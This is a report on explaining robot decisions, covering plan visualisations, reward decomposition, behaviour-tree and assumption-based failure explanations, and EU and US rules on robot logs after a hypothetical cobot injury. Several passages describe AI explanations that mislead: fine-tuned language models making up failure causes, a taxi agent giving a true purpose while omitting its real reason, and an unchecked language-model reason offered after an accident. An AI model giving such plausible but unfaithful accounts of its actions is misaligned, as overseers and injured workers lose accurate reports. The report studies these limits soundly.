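In places such as hazardous-materials warehouses, a supervisor may have to approve a plan before the robots carry it out. A drawing of all the routes at once is hard to check, because two lines can cross without a collision if the robots pass the crossing at different times. Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2020), in *MAPS-X*, split the plan into stretches of time and draw one picture for each, so that no lines cross within a picture. In symbols, the positions p of any two robots i and j must satisfy

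pᵢ(t) ≠ pⱼ(t′), for all times t and t′ in the same stretch

The program adds one moment of the plan at a time to a picture and starts a new picture when two routes would cross. Each picture therefore covers the longest possible stretch, and the program uses the fewest possible pictures for a given plan.

The table shows it applied to a small plan from *Flexible and Explainable Solutions for Multi-Agent Path Finding Problems* (Bogatarkan, 2021). Two robots move between numbered cells, and both must pass through cell 7.

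| Time | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cell 11 | Cell 8 | First |
| 1 | Cell 7 | Cell 8 | First |
| 2 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 | Second |
| 3 | Cell 5 (goal) | Cell 6 | Third |
| 4 | – | Cell 2 (goal) | Third |

At time 2, Robot 2 enters cell 7, which Robot 1 has already used in the first picture, so the program starts a second picture. The same happens with cell 6 at time 3. A plan in which robots follow each other closely therefore needs many pictures, even if it is short and safe.

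A supervisor who sees no crossing lines can be sure that the planned routes are safe during that stretch. This holds even if a robot runs a little early or late, because the rule compares positions at all times within the stretch. It no longer holds if one robot is still finishing the stretch shown in the first picture when another begins the stretch shown in the second. The lines also have to be drawn as wide as the robots, an extension that Kottinger and colleagues describe as easy.

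Their planner can also search for plans that need fewer pictures. In one simulated corridor, one robot closely followed another, and their plan needed three pictures. With a limit of two, one robot waited until the other was far ahead. This plan was easier to check but took longer to carry out. Finding such plans also takes longer, based on 200 runs for each table row.

| Simulated setting | Limit on pictures | Runs that found a plan | Average planning time |
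|---|---|---|---|
| Open space, two robots | None | 100% | 4 s |
| Open space, two robots | One | 90.5% | 11 s |
| Hallway, three robots | None | 100% | 4.2 s |
| Hallway, three robots | Two | 100% | 6.2 s |
| Hallway, three robots | One | 93.5% | 28.6 s |

A simpler version finishes a plan first and then counts the pictures. With a limit of one picture in the open space, it succeeded in only 7% of runs.

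A warehouse has far more than two or three robots. A later paper, *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2022), adapts a planner that handles each robot separately, which works better for large fleets. Limiting the number of pictures makes planning much harder in principle, and even with two robots, the time a complete search needs can grow exponentially with the size of the map. The paper's fastest version takes about as long as ordinary planning and produces plans with far fewer pictures, but it can miss an existing solution.

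Neither method reduces the number of lines in a picture, and a supervisor could hardly follow a thousand of them. Kottinger and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that people can check the pictures easily because the brain detects crossing lines early in visual processing, but they did not test this with supervisors.

### Answering "Why does Robot 2 wait?"

An engineer who watches the plan in the table might ask why Robot 2 waits in cell 8. Bogatarkan's program answers by looking for another plan. It uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes down the rules of a valid plan and a solver searches for plans that satisfy them. To answer the question, the program adds a rule that Robot 2 must not wait there and searches again. There are three possible results:

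- If Robot 2 would collide with another robot, the answer is that it has to wait.
- If there is an equally good plan without the wait, the program presents it.
- If every plan without the wait takes longer, the program presents one and adds that the robot will be late.

In this case the solver finds an equally good plan, so the answer begins, "Actually, Robot 2 does not have to wait at Cell 8". In the new plan, Robot 2 goes first and Robot 1 waits for one step instead. The answer is correct but could mislead an engineer into thinking the delay was unnecessary. Both robots start next to cell 7 and can't enter it together, so one has to wait. A more helpful answer would be "One of the two robots has to wait, and the planner chose Robot 2".

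The same program can explain why no plan exists. In another example, two robots must swap places on a small map full of obstacles. The program reports where they would collide and that Robot 2 would hit an obstacle in cell 2. This suggests removing that obstacle, which a layout designer could act on at once. Bogatarkan reports working with a logistics company to apply the methods, but the published examples use small grids.

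Anyone can check these answers exactly, because the rules are written down and a short program can go through the new plan cell by cell to confirm that there are no collisions. A learned network has no such list of rules, so the same search can't explain what it does. Even for a planner, the search shows only which plans were possible. When two plans are equally good, there may be no further reason why the planner returned one of them.

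The answers also explain the plan rather than what actually happens on the warehouse floor. If Robot 2 has stopped because a wheel jammed, the plan still shows it moving, and a search for alternative plans will not find the cause. Brandao and colleagues therefore list explanations of breakdowns and unexpectedly slow robots as a separate type.

### A learned policy in a simulated warehouse

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (Iucci, 2021), a master's thesis written at the telecoms company Ericsson, studies a learned policy that controls a robot's speed in a simulated warehouse with shelves, conveyor belts and people. An ordinary navigation program steers the small wheeled robot. When an obstacle is close, the policy, a neural network, multiplies the robot's speed by one of 12 factors, from 0 (stop) to 1.4.

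Iucci explained single decisions with *reward decomposition*. Reinforcement learning normally adds all rewards into one number, which hides the reasons for it. Iucci kept five types apart, with a separate branch of the network for each. They cover the distance to obstacles, a suitable speed, progress towards the goal, collisions, and whether the robot is turning towards an obstacle. The total value of an action is the sum of its parts:

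Q(s,a) = Σᵣ Qᵣ(s,a)

The program explains why the robot preferred one action to another by subtracting the parts of one from the parts of the other. The numbers below are made up.

| Reward type r | Slow down | Keep speed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | −8 | −20 | +12 |
| Speed | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| Collision | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Goal | 6 | 20 | −14 |
| Direction | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | +6 |

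The robot slows down because 9 is more than 3. Five differences may be too many for a quick answer, so the program also looks for a *minimal sufficient explanation*. The disadvantages of slowing down add up to 17, and the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is obstacle and speed, which total 21. Without the smaller of these two, only 12 would remain. The goal reward, at 14, is enough to outweigh that, so the explanation includes it as the main disadvantage. In words, the robot slowed down to keep away from the obstacle and move at a safe speed, although this delayed its delivery.

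This explanation comes from the numbers that determine the action, so its fidelity can be high. It is still incomplete because it doesn't show what in the sensor data led the network to predict a low obstacle reward, for example whether the obstacle was a person or a shelf.

However, the charts in the thesis seem to depart from this method. They compare the rewards that each speed would earn under the hand-written reward function, while the network chooses by its own estimates of long-term reward. After training, the robot chose the speed with the highest reward on the chart in only 44% of steps. In one example, it turned towards an obstacle at almost full speed, although slowing to 40% had a higher reward on the chart. An engineer can use such a chart to spot where the network's choices differ from those the designer's rewards favour, but not to find out why the network chose a different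 speed.

Iucci also summarized the whole policy with Hayes and Shah's template method. For each combination of obstacle distance and speed, the program finds the most frequent action and puts it into a sentence. The first sentence is "I will stop if the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone", which means within about 30 cm. The thesis includes the counts behind the summary, so readers can calculate how often the robot did what the sentences describe.

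| Situation | Action in the summary | Robot took that action | Robot sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the critical zone | Stop | 46% | 15% |
| Obstacle in the warning zone (30 to 62 cm) | Slow down | 31% | 27% |
| Obstacle further away, robot slow | Keep the same speed | 33% | 31% |
| Obstacle further away, robot at medium or high speed | Speed up | 35% | 35% |
| All 52,233 steps | – | 35% | 28% |

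The summary matches about a third of the robot's decisions. A robot that picked one of the 12 factors at random would match it about 26% of the time. The sentence about the critical zone is the most dangerous, because a worker who relied on it would expect the robot to stop, but the robot chose to speed up in about one in seven of the steps in that zone. The counts come from while the network was still learning, so the finished policy may match the summary better.

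This problem arises because the method keeps only the most frequent action, even when its lead is narrow. Iucci acknowledges this limitation. Printing the percentage beside each sentence would solve much of the problem.

The summary was more useful for finding faults. When Iucci queried a barely trained version of the network about its behavior at high speed, the answer was that it speeds up when an obstacle is in the critical zone. A developer would see at once that this policy is unsafe, although the percentages suggest that the answer is based on only about 33 steps. For the trained network, Iucci noted the summary's statement that the robot keeps the same speed when it is slow and the way is clear, and proposed changing the reward function to discourage this. But in that situation the robot kept its speed 3,258 times, sped up 3,092 times and slowed down 3,019 times, so the network had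 hardly any preference, which may be the more important fault.

### How a behaviour tree answers questions

Engineers often program assembly robots with behaviour trees, like the one in the care-home robot that Galeas and colleagues studied. A behaviour tree is a hierarchy of steps. A *sequence* runs its steps in order and fails if any of them fails. A *fallback* tries its options in order until one works. A *retry* repeats a step that has failed. The branches end in actions, such as raising the robot's torso, and checks, such as whether the gripper is holding something.

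*Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees* (Han, Giger and colleagues, 2021) presents a behavior tree for a robot that collects gearbox parts and inserts a large gear into a machine. To pick up a screw, the robot drives to the screw station, detects a screw and grasps it, with up to three retries. If it still fails, a fallback makes it ask a person for help.

The full tree is too deep for short answers, so the researchers' program skips retries and repeated names and sorts the rest into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions. It can then answer questions by moving up or down the tree.

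| Question | Where the program looks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | The step that is running | "I scan scene for collision avoidance" |
| Why are you doing this? | The nearest step above it with a different name | "…in order to insert large gear" |
| What is your subgoal? | The top of the current branch | "My subgoal is to go insert large gear" |
| How do you achieve your subgoal? | The steps below the subgoal | Move to see the chuck, detect it, insert the gear |
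| What went wrong? | The failed step below a fallback or retry | "I could not insert large gear because look at chuck failed" |

(The chuck is the part of the machine that holds the gear.)

The tree controls the robot, so answers about what the robot is doing and which step failed are faithful by construction. But they are only as informative as the names programmers gave the steps. In Han and colleagues' second example, a simulated taxi, one answer is "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger".

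The taxi example also shows that an explanation can give a correct purpose for an action but omit the real reason. The agent follows an optimal policy that takes a longer route to avoid a toll. When someone asks why it is moving right, it answers that it is going to reach the passenger. This is true, but the shorter route also leads to the passenger, and the agent took the longer one because of the toll. Han and colleagues suggest drawing the robot's tree beside the one a person expected and highlighting the differences. The person would see where the routes diverge but would still need an explanation of the toll.

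Explanations of failures are similarly limited. The answer "look at chuck failed" identifies the step that failed but not the cause, such as a blocked camera or a jammed motor. If a developer used a VLA for the grasping step, the tree could explain why the robot was picking up a screw but not why the gripper missed it. Han and colleagues demonstrated the answers on examples and say they still need a study with non-experts.

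### Telling people why a step failed

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) added the missing causes by manually inserting *assumption checkers* into a behaviour tree, and tested the result on people. Each checker monitors a condition that a step depends on, such as whether the camera image is up to date or an object is within reach. If an assumption no longer holds, the robot can report the problem before it attempts the step.

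They filmed a Fetch robot putting a screw into a caddy for a gearbox kit. The set imitated a factory, and an experimenter caused three failures by emptying the screw bin, moving it or putting the caddy out of reach. The robot gave one of three messages:

- The *basic* message was "I could not complete my task."
- The *reactive* message came after the failure and named the failed step, for instance that the robot had failed to pick up a screw because it could not detect one.
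- The *proactive* message came earlier and named the violated assumption, followed by what the robot would be unable to do.

The researchers recruited people online and analysed answers from 186 of them. Each person watched three videos, each with a different message and a different failure, and chose the cause of each failure from a list. The table shows how many chose correctly. Each figure is based on about 60 people.

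| Failure | Basic message | Reactive message | Proactive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Screw bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The proactive message did best every time. As in the study by Das and colleagues, the comparison partly tests reading comprehension, because the message includes the cause. But workers also need to be told the cause. People could see some causes for themselves, which is why 59% noticed the moved bin even with the basic message.

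The most important result came from the test with an empty bin. With the reactive message, 52% of people thought the bin contained screws that the robot had failed to detect, compared with 5% with the basic message. The reactive message was accurate, because the robot had been unable to detect a screw, but it led people to suspect the robot's vision. In a real factory, they might have cleaned the camera when they should have refilled the bin. The reactive message did leave fewer people unsure or choosing some other wrong cause, about 10% compared with about 71% with the basic message.

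Of the 186 participants, 127 preferred the proactive message, 49 the reactive one and 7 the basic one. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.5 for the proactive system, 4.1 for the reactive one and 3.7 for the basic one. The proactive message both came earlier and included the cause, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Participants also didn't have to repair anything, so the next test for a factory would be whether workers restart the robot faster.

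### Explaining through violated assumptions

Several assumptions may fail at once, and a worker then has to know which one to fix first. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, address this by estimating how much each assumption matters. They used a simulated robot that arranges nine coloured blocks on a table. The method has three steps:

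1. Checkers test each assumption that the robot's control software relies on, such as whether the blocks are within reach.
2. A model trained on earlier attempts estimates the probability of success from the checkers' results.
3. The program changes one result, for example from "violated" to "satisfied", and calculates the probability again.

At one point in a test run, five assumptions were violated and the estimated chance of success was about 5%. The program calculated that the estimate would rise to 75% if the robot could grip the blocks it had to place. A plain list of the five violations would not have shown that this was the place to start. Once the robot could grip the blocks, the estimate rose to about 75%. The most useful change was then to bring some scattered blocks within reach, which would have raised the estimate to 90%.

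However, the program changes only the input to its model, not anything on the table. "My chance would have been 75%" therefore describes earlier attempts in which the robot could grip the blocks, and those attempts may have been easier in other ways too. To confirm the cause, someone would have to make the blocks grippable, change nothing else and run the task repeatedly.

The model learned from 47 attempts, and Cao and colleagues tested it on another 19. Its AUROC was 0.92, so it separated successes from failures well. Its estimated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 8.6 percentage points. With so few attempts, both figures are uncertain.

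Cao and colleagues judged the explanations themselves. They admit that this was easier for them than it would be for others, because they had named the assumptions and knew what "setup_grippable" and "hasPossession" meant. A factory worker would need ordinary words, and Cao and colleagues propose testing whether a language model could supply them.

### Language models and figures from working sites

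Templates produce awkward sentences, and one of LeMasurier and colleagues' participants asked for grammatical ones. A language model would fix the grammar and could answer follow-up questions. *A Generalizable Architecture for Explaining Robot Failures Using Behavior Trees* (Tagliamonte, Maccaline and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, combines the two approaches. It would be safest to take the failed step and the violated assumption from the behavior tree and use the language model only to rephrase them. Even then, somebody should compare the new wording with the original, because Galeas and colleagues' rewrites added claims that the care-home robot's log did not support.

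Language models that work out the cause of a failure from the logs are less dependable. Scheltinga, in *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, notes that models explaining navigation failures from robot logs often give answers of uneven quality, and proposes training them further on such explanations. But *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) reports that models trained in this way did worse in unfamiliar settings and made up explanations of failures. Changes to a warehouse's layout or products would keep creating such settings.

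That paper also describes a use that suits large fleets, in which a vision-language model writes a reason for each failure and a program groups the reasons by common cause, such as faults in gripping or control. A manager with hundreds of stopped robots could then see which problem to fix first. A few wrong explanations would matter less here than in a report on a single accident, as long as they did not all give the same wrong cause. For manipulation, the researchers tested the method on robots doing kitchen tasks, so the results may not apply to packing or assembly.

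Nomagic's own figure for its warehouse robots measures how often they need help, and the success rate in the Mercedes-Benz pilot measures the share of attempts that succeeded. Neither of these figures from working sites measures how quickly people find the cause when a robot stops, or how often they identify the wrong cause.

A warehouse could measure this without a laboratory by switching the explanations on in some weeks and off in others, then recording how long each stopped robot takes to restart and whether the first repair works. The second measure matters because an explanation can make people faster but still direct them to the wrong part, as the reactive message might have done with the empty screw bin.

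## What do laws and standards require?

A cobot is a robot arm that works beside people without a fence. Suppose a manufacturer delivers one to a European factory in February 2027. One learned network, the policy, chooses the arm's movements. Another processes camera images and should slow the arm when someone comes close. In March, the arm swings left at a packing station and breaks a worker's wrist. An investigator wants to know why it swung left and why it didn't slow down.

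A law can require a record, such as the camera images and motor commands from the seconds before a robot hits someone. It can require information that people can use, such as a manual that lists the lighting in which the camera misses people. It can also require an explanation of why the robot hit someone, but an investigator can't rely on one unless somebody has shown that it matches what the robot's neural networks computed. The main European and American rules impose many duties to record and inform but few to explain, and none requires a test of whether an explanation matches what the networks computed.

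### How a robot becomes high-risk in the EU

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. A robot's AI counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Annex III separately lists uses that make an AI system high-risk, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

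A robot with a learned policy can fall outside both lists. If an ordinary safety controller limits a cobot's speed and force, and the learned policy only packs boxes, the manufacturer can usually do its own assessment of the machine. The policy is then probably not high-risk, even though it moves the arm. The cobot in the accident is more likely to count as high-risk, because a learned network performs a safety function.

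*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. AI that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's duties for high-risk systems apply directly to products in Section A but barely apply to those in Section B. Medical devices remain in Section A, so surgical robots and factory robots now follow different rules. The supply robot in the hospital corridor also counts as machinery because it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone.

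| System | Source of the duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with "self-evolving" behaviour | Machinery Regulation as it stands | 20 January 2027 |
| Annex III system, such as one that scores workers | AI Act, directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Surgical robot with high-risk AI | AI Act, directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory or supply robot with high-risk AI | Future additions to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

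If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a surgical robot before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Existing systems intended for public authorities must meet the duties by August 2030.

### Logs, instructions and oversight

Articles 12, 13 and 14 of the Act contain the duties closest to explanation. *Article 12* (European Commission edition) requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, including the start and end time of each use, but it has no such list for robots. A log like that of SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, might well satisfy the article even though it records each instruction without the reason for it.

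The European Commission's text of *Article 13* sets out the information that deployers, the organisations that use a system, must receive. A hospital that uses a robot, for example, must receive instructions that cover the robot's accuracy, its known risks and, where relevant, how to interpret its logs. The instructions must also describe the robot's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a manufacturer whose robot lacks this ability has nothing to describe. The accuracy figures cover the robot's performance, not its explanations.

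*Article 14*, also from the European Commission, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, override it, stop it safely and interpret its output correctly, using any available interpretation tools. The article doesn't set a test for whether an explanation is faithful, so a manufacturer could offer an unfaithful heatmap as an interpretation tool. However, the word "correctly" could be read as requiring faithful explanations, since a surgeon who believes a false explanation has not interpreted the output correctly.

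Technical standards could supply the test. Manufacturers that follow the EU's official "harmonised" standards can presume they comply with the Act. However, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published. The rest are still in development.

### Does the right to an explanation reach a robot?

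*Article 86*, on the European Commission's site, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions. The worker with the broken wrist would have to meet all of these conditions:

- The system is on the Annex III list. Surgical and factory robots become high-risk through Annex I instead.
- The deployer took a decision based on the system's output. When a policy sends a command to a motor, the factory has not decided anything.
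- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. A broken wrist is serious enough, but the blow still wasn't the factory's decision.

The right therefore doesn't apply to the movement of either kind of robot, but it could apply to decisions that people make around the robot. Suppose the factory scores workers' behaviour with an AI system and disciplines the injured worker for standing too close. Annex III covers such uses in employment, so the worker could ask what part the score played. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, also lists employment among its examples, along with credit, insurance and housing.

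Even then, the employer only has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A false explanation would not do that, but Article 86 doesn't require anyone to check that the explanation is true.

### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms. It has specific rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy:

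- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
- Where relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why".

The regulation also requires that a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software remain available for five years after each upload, for all machines within its scope.

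These records serve "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Neither the injured worker nor a union safety representative can demand them under this rule, although a court might order their release under other laws. Because of the one-year limit, an authority that asked in April 2028 about the accident in March 2027 might find nothing.

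The duty to record decisions covers only the safety software. In the accident, that includes the network that should have slowed the arm but probably not the policy that swung it left. The investigator could therefore learn that the safety network detected nobody but have no record of why the arm moved.

The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which machines the term covers. A robot that continues to learn at work clearly qualifies. A manufacturer could argue that a network that doesn't change after delivery does not evolve. The rules on risk assessment give this some support, since they refer to an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. The opposite view is that any safety function produced by machine learning should count, because its behaviour came from training and not from rules an engineer wrote. If the narrower view prevails, the cobot's manufacturer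 might not have to record the safety network's decisions.

The duty to communicate "what" and "why" is the closest EU law comes to requiring a robot to explain its actions. But it covers planned actions, so it would not require the cobot to explain the blow afterwards. A display that reads "Moving left to fetch the next box" could satisfy the requirement, even though a worker can check only the movement, once the robot moves, and not the reason.

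### The gap until 2028

The amendment requires the European Commission to add rules for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on logs and their storage, instructions, oversight, and reporting serious incidents. The amendment does not list Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, so the new rules need not give the factory equivalent duties. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that the effect will depend on the exact wording.

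Trade unions object to this arrangement. Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that machinery now lacks AI-specific safeguards and that standards cannot replace law in the meantime. They describe an imaginary forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

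Their objection is partly right, because nobody yet knows how much of the AI Act the new rules will preserve. But the amendment took no existing protection away from workers, since the Act's duties for machinery had not yet started to apply. Without the move to Section B, those duties would start in August 2028, on the same date as for other products. The Machinery Regulation's duty to record safety decisions starts about 18 months earlier. It could cover a forklift like the one in the example if the braking system counts as self-evolving, although the driver would still have no right to see the data.

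### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates surgical robots as medical devices and has no role in the factory accident. Its main statements on transparency are recommendations. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), which the FDA issued with the Canadian and British regulators, describes transparency as clearly communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic. A manufacturer can therefore follow these recommendations even if nobody can explain the device's logic.

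The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that labelling describe the model's inputs, outputs, performance and known limitations. It also warns that explanation tools can mislead users, and recommends that manufacturers validate them through appropriate testing. This comes closer to addressing fidelity than anything in the EU texts. But the draft doesn't specify a fidelity test, so a manufacturer might test only whether users understand the explanation.

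If a surgical arm struck a nurse and caused a serious injury, the manufacturer would have to report it to the FDA, generally within 30 days of learning of it. The report would describe the accident, but the requirement doesn't ensure that the arm recorded its sensor data.

### IEEE 7001 and the robot event recorder

IEEE 7001-2021 is the final version of the transparency standard that Winfield, Booth and colleagues described in draft. The draft defined transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. That definition includes something like fidelity, but the grades mainly reflect which functions and records a system provides. Even the reasons logged at level 4 for investigators could be sentences that a language model generated and nobody has tested against the policy.

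Each group has its own grade, so a cobot that answers workers' "why" questions could reach level 3 for users but level 0 for investigators. After an accident, an investigator would then have nothing to compare with the reason the cobot gave the worker that day. The standard is voluntary. It is also not an EU harmonised standard, so following it does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

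*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. Winfield and colleagues later set out a process for investigating accidents with social robots, arguing that a recorder is of little use without people trained and authorised to interpret it. In 2022, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* offered a draft open standard for a device or software module that securely records sensor data, motor activity and control decisions. The draft was meant for discussion and has no legal force.

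### What the investigator would have

The table applies each rule to the cobot accident of March 2027.

| Rule or proposal | What it generally asks for | What the investigator gets |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12–14 | A record and usable information | Nothing directly, because the cobot is machinery |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a deployer's decision | Nothing about the blow |
| Machinery Regulation | A record, and communication of planned actions | Data on the safety network, through an authority, if it counts as self-evolving |
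| FDA guidance | Usable information | Nothing, because the cobot is not a medical device |
| IEEE 7001 | Records, information or explanations, depending on the level | Whatever the manufacturer chose to provide |
| Event recorder | A record | Sensor data and motor commands for the whole arm, if someone fitted one |

Engineers can use a record to test an explanation, though the record is not itself an explanation. Suppose the safety network's log contains no detection of a person in the two seconds before the blow. An engineer with the camera images could remove the glare from a nearby window, run the network on them again and see whether it now detects the worker. This test requires the images and an exact copy of the network. But data on "decision-making" need not include every image, and a log of software versions identifies the network without preserving a copy.

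The investigator may have only the manufacturer's account of why the arm swung to the left. The manufacturer could ask a language model for a reason and get a convincing one, such as that the arm was making room for the next box. Without a record of the policy's inputs, nobody can rerun the policy to check whether that is true.
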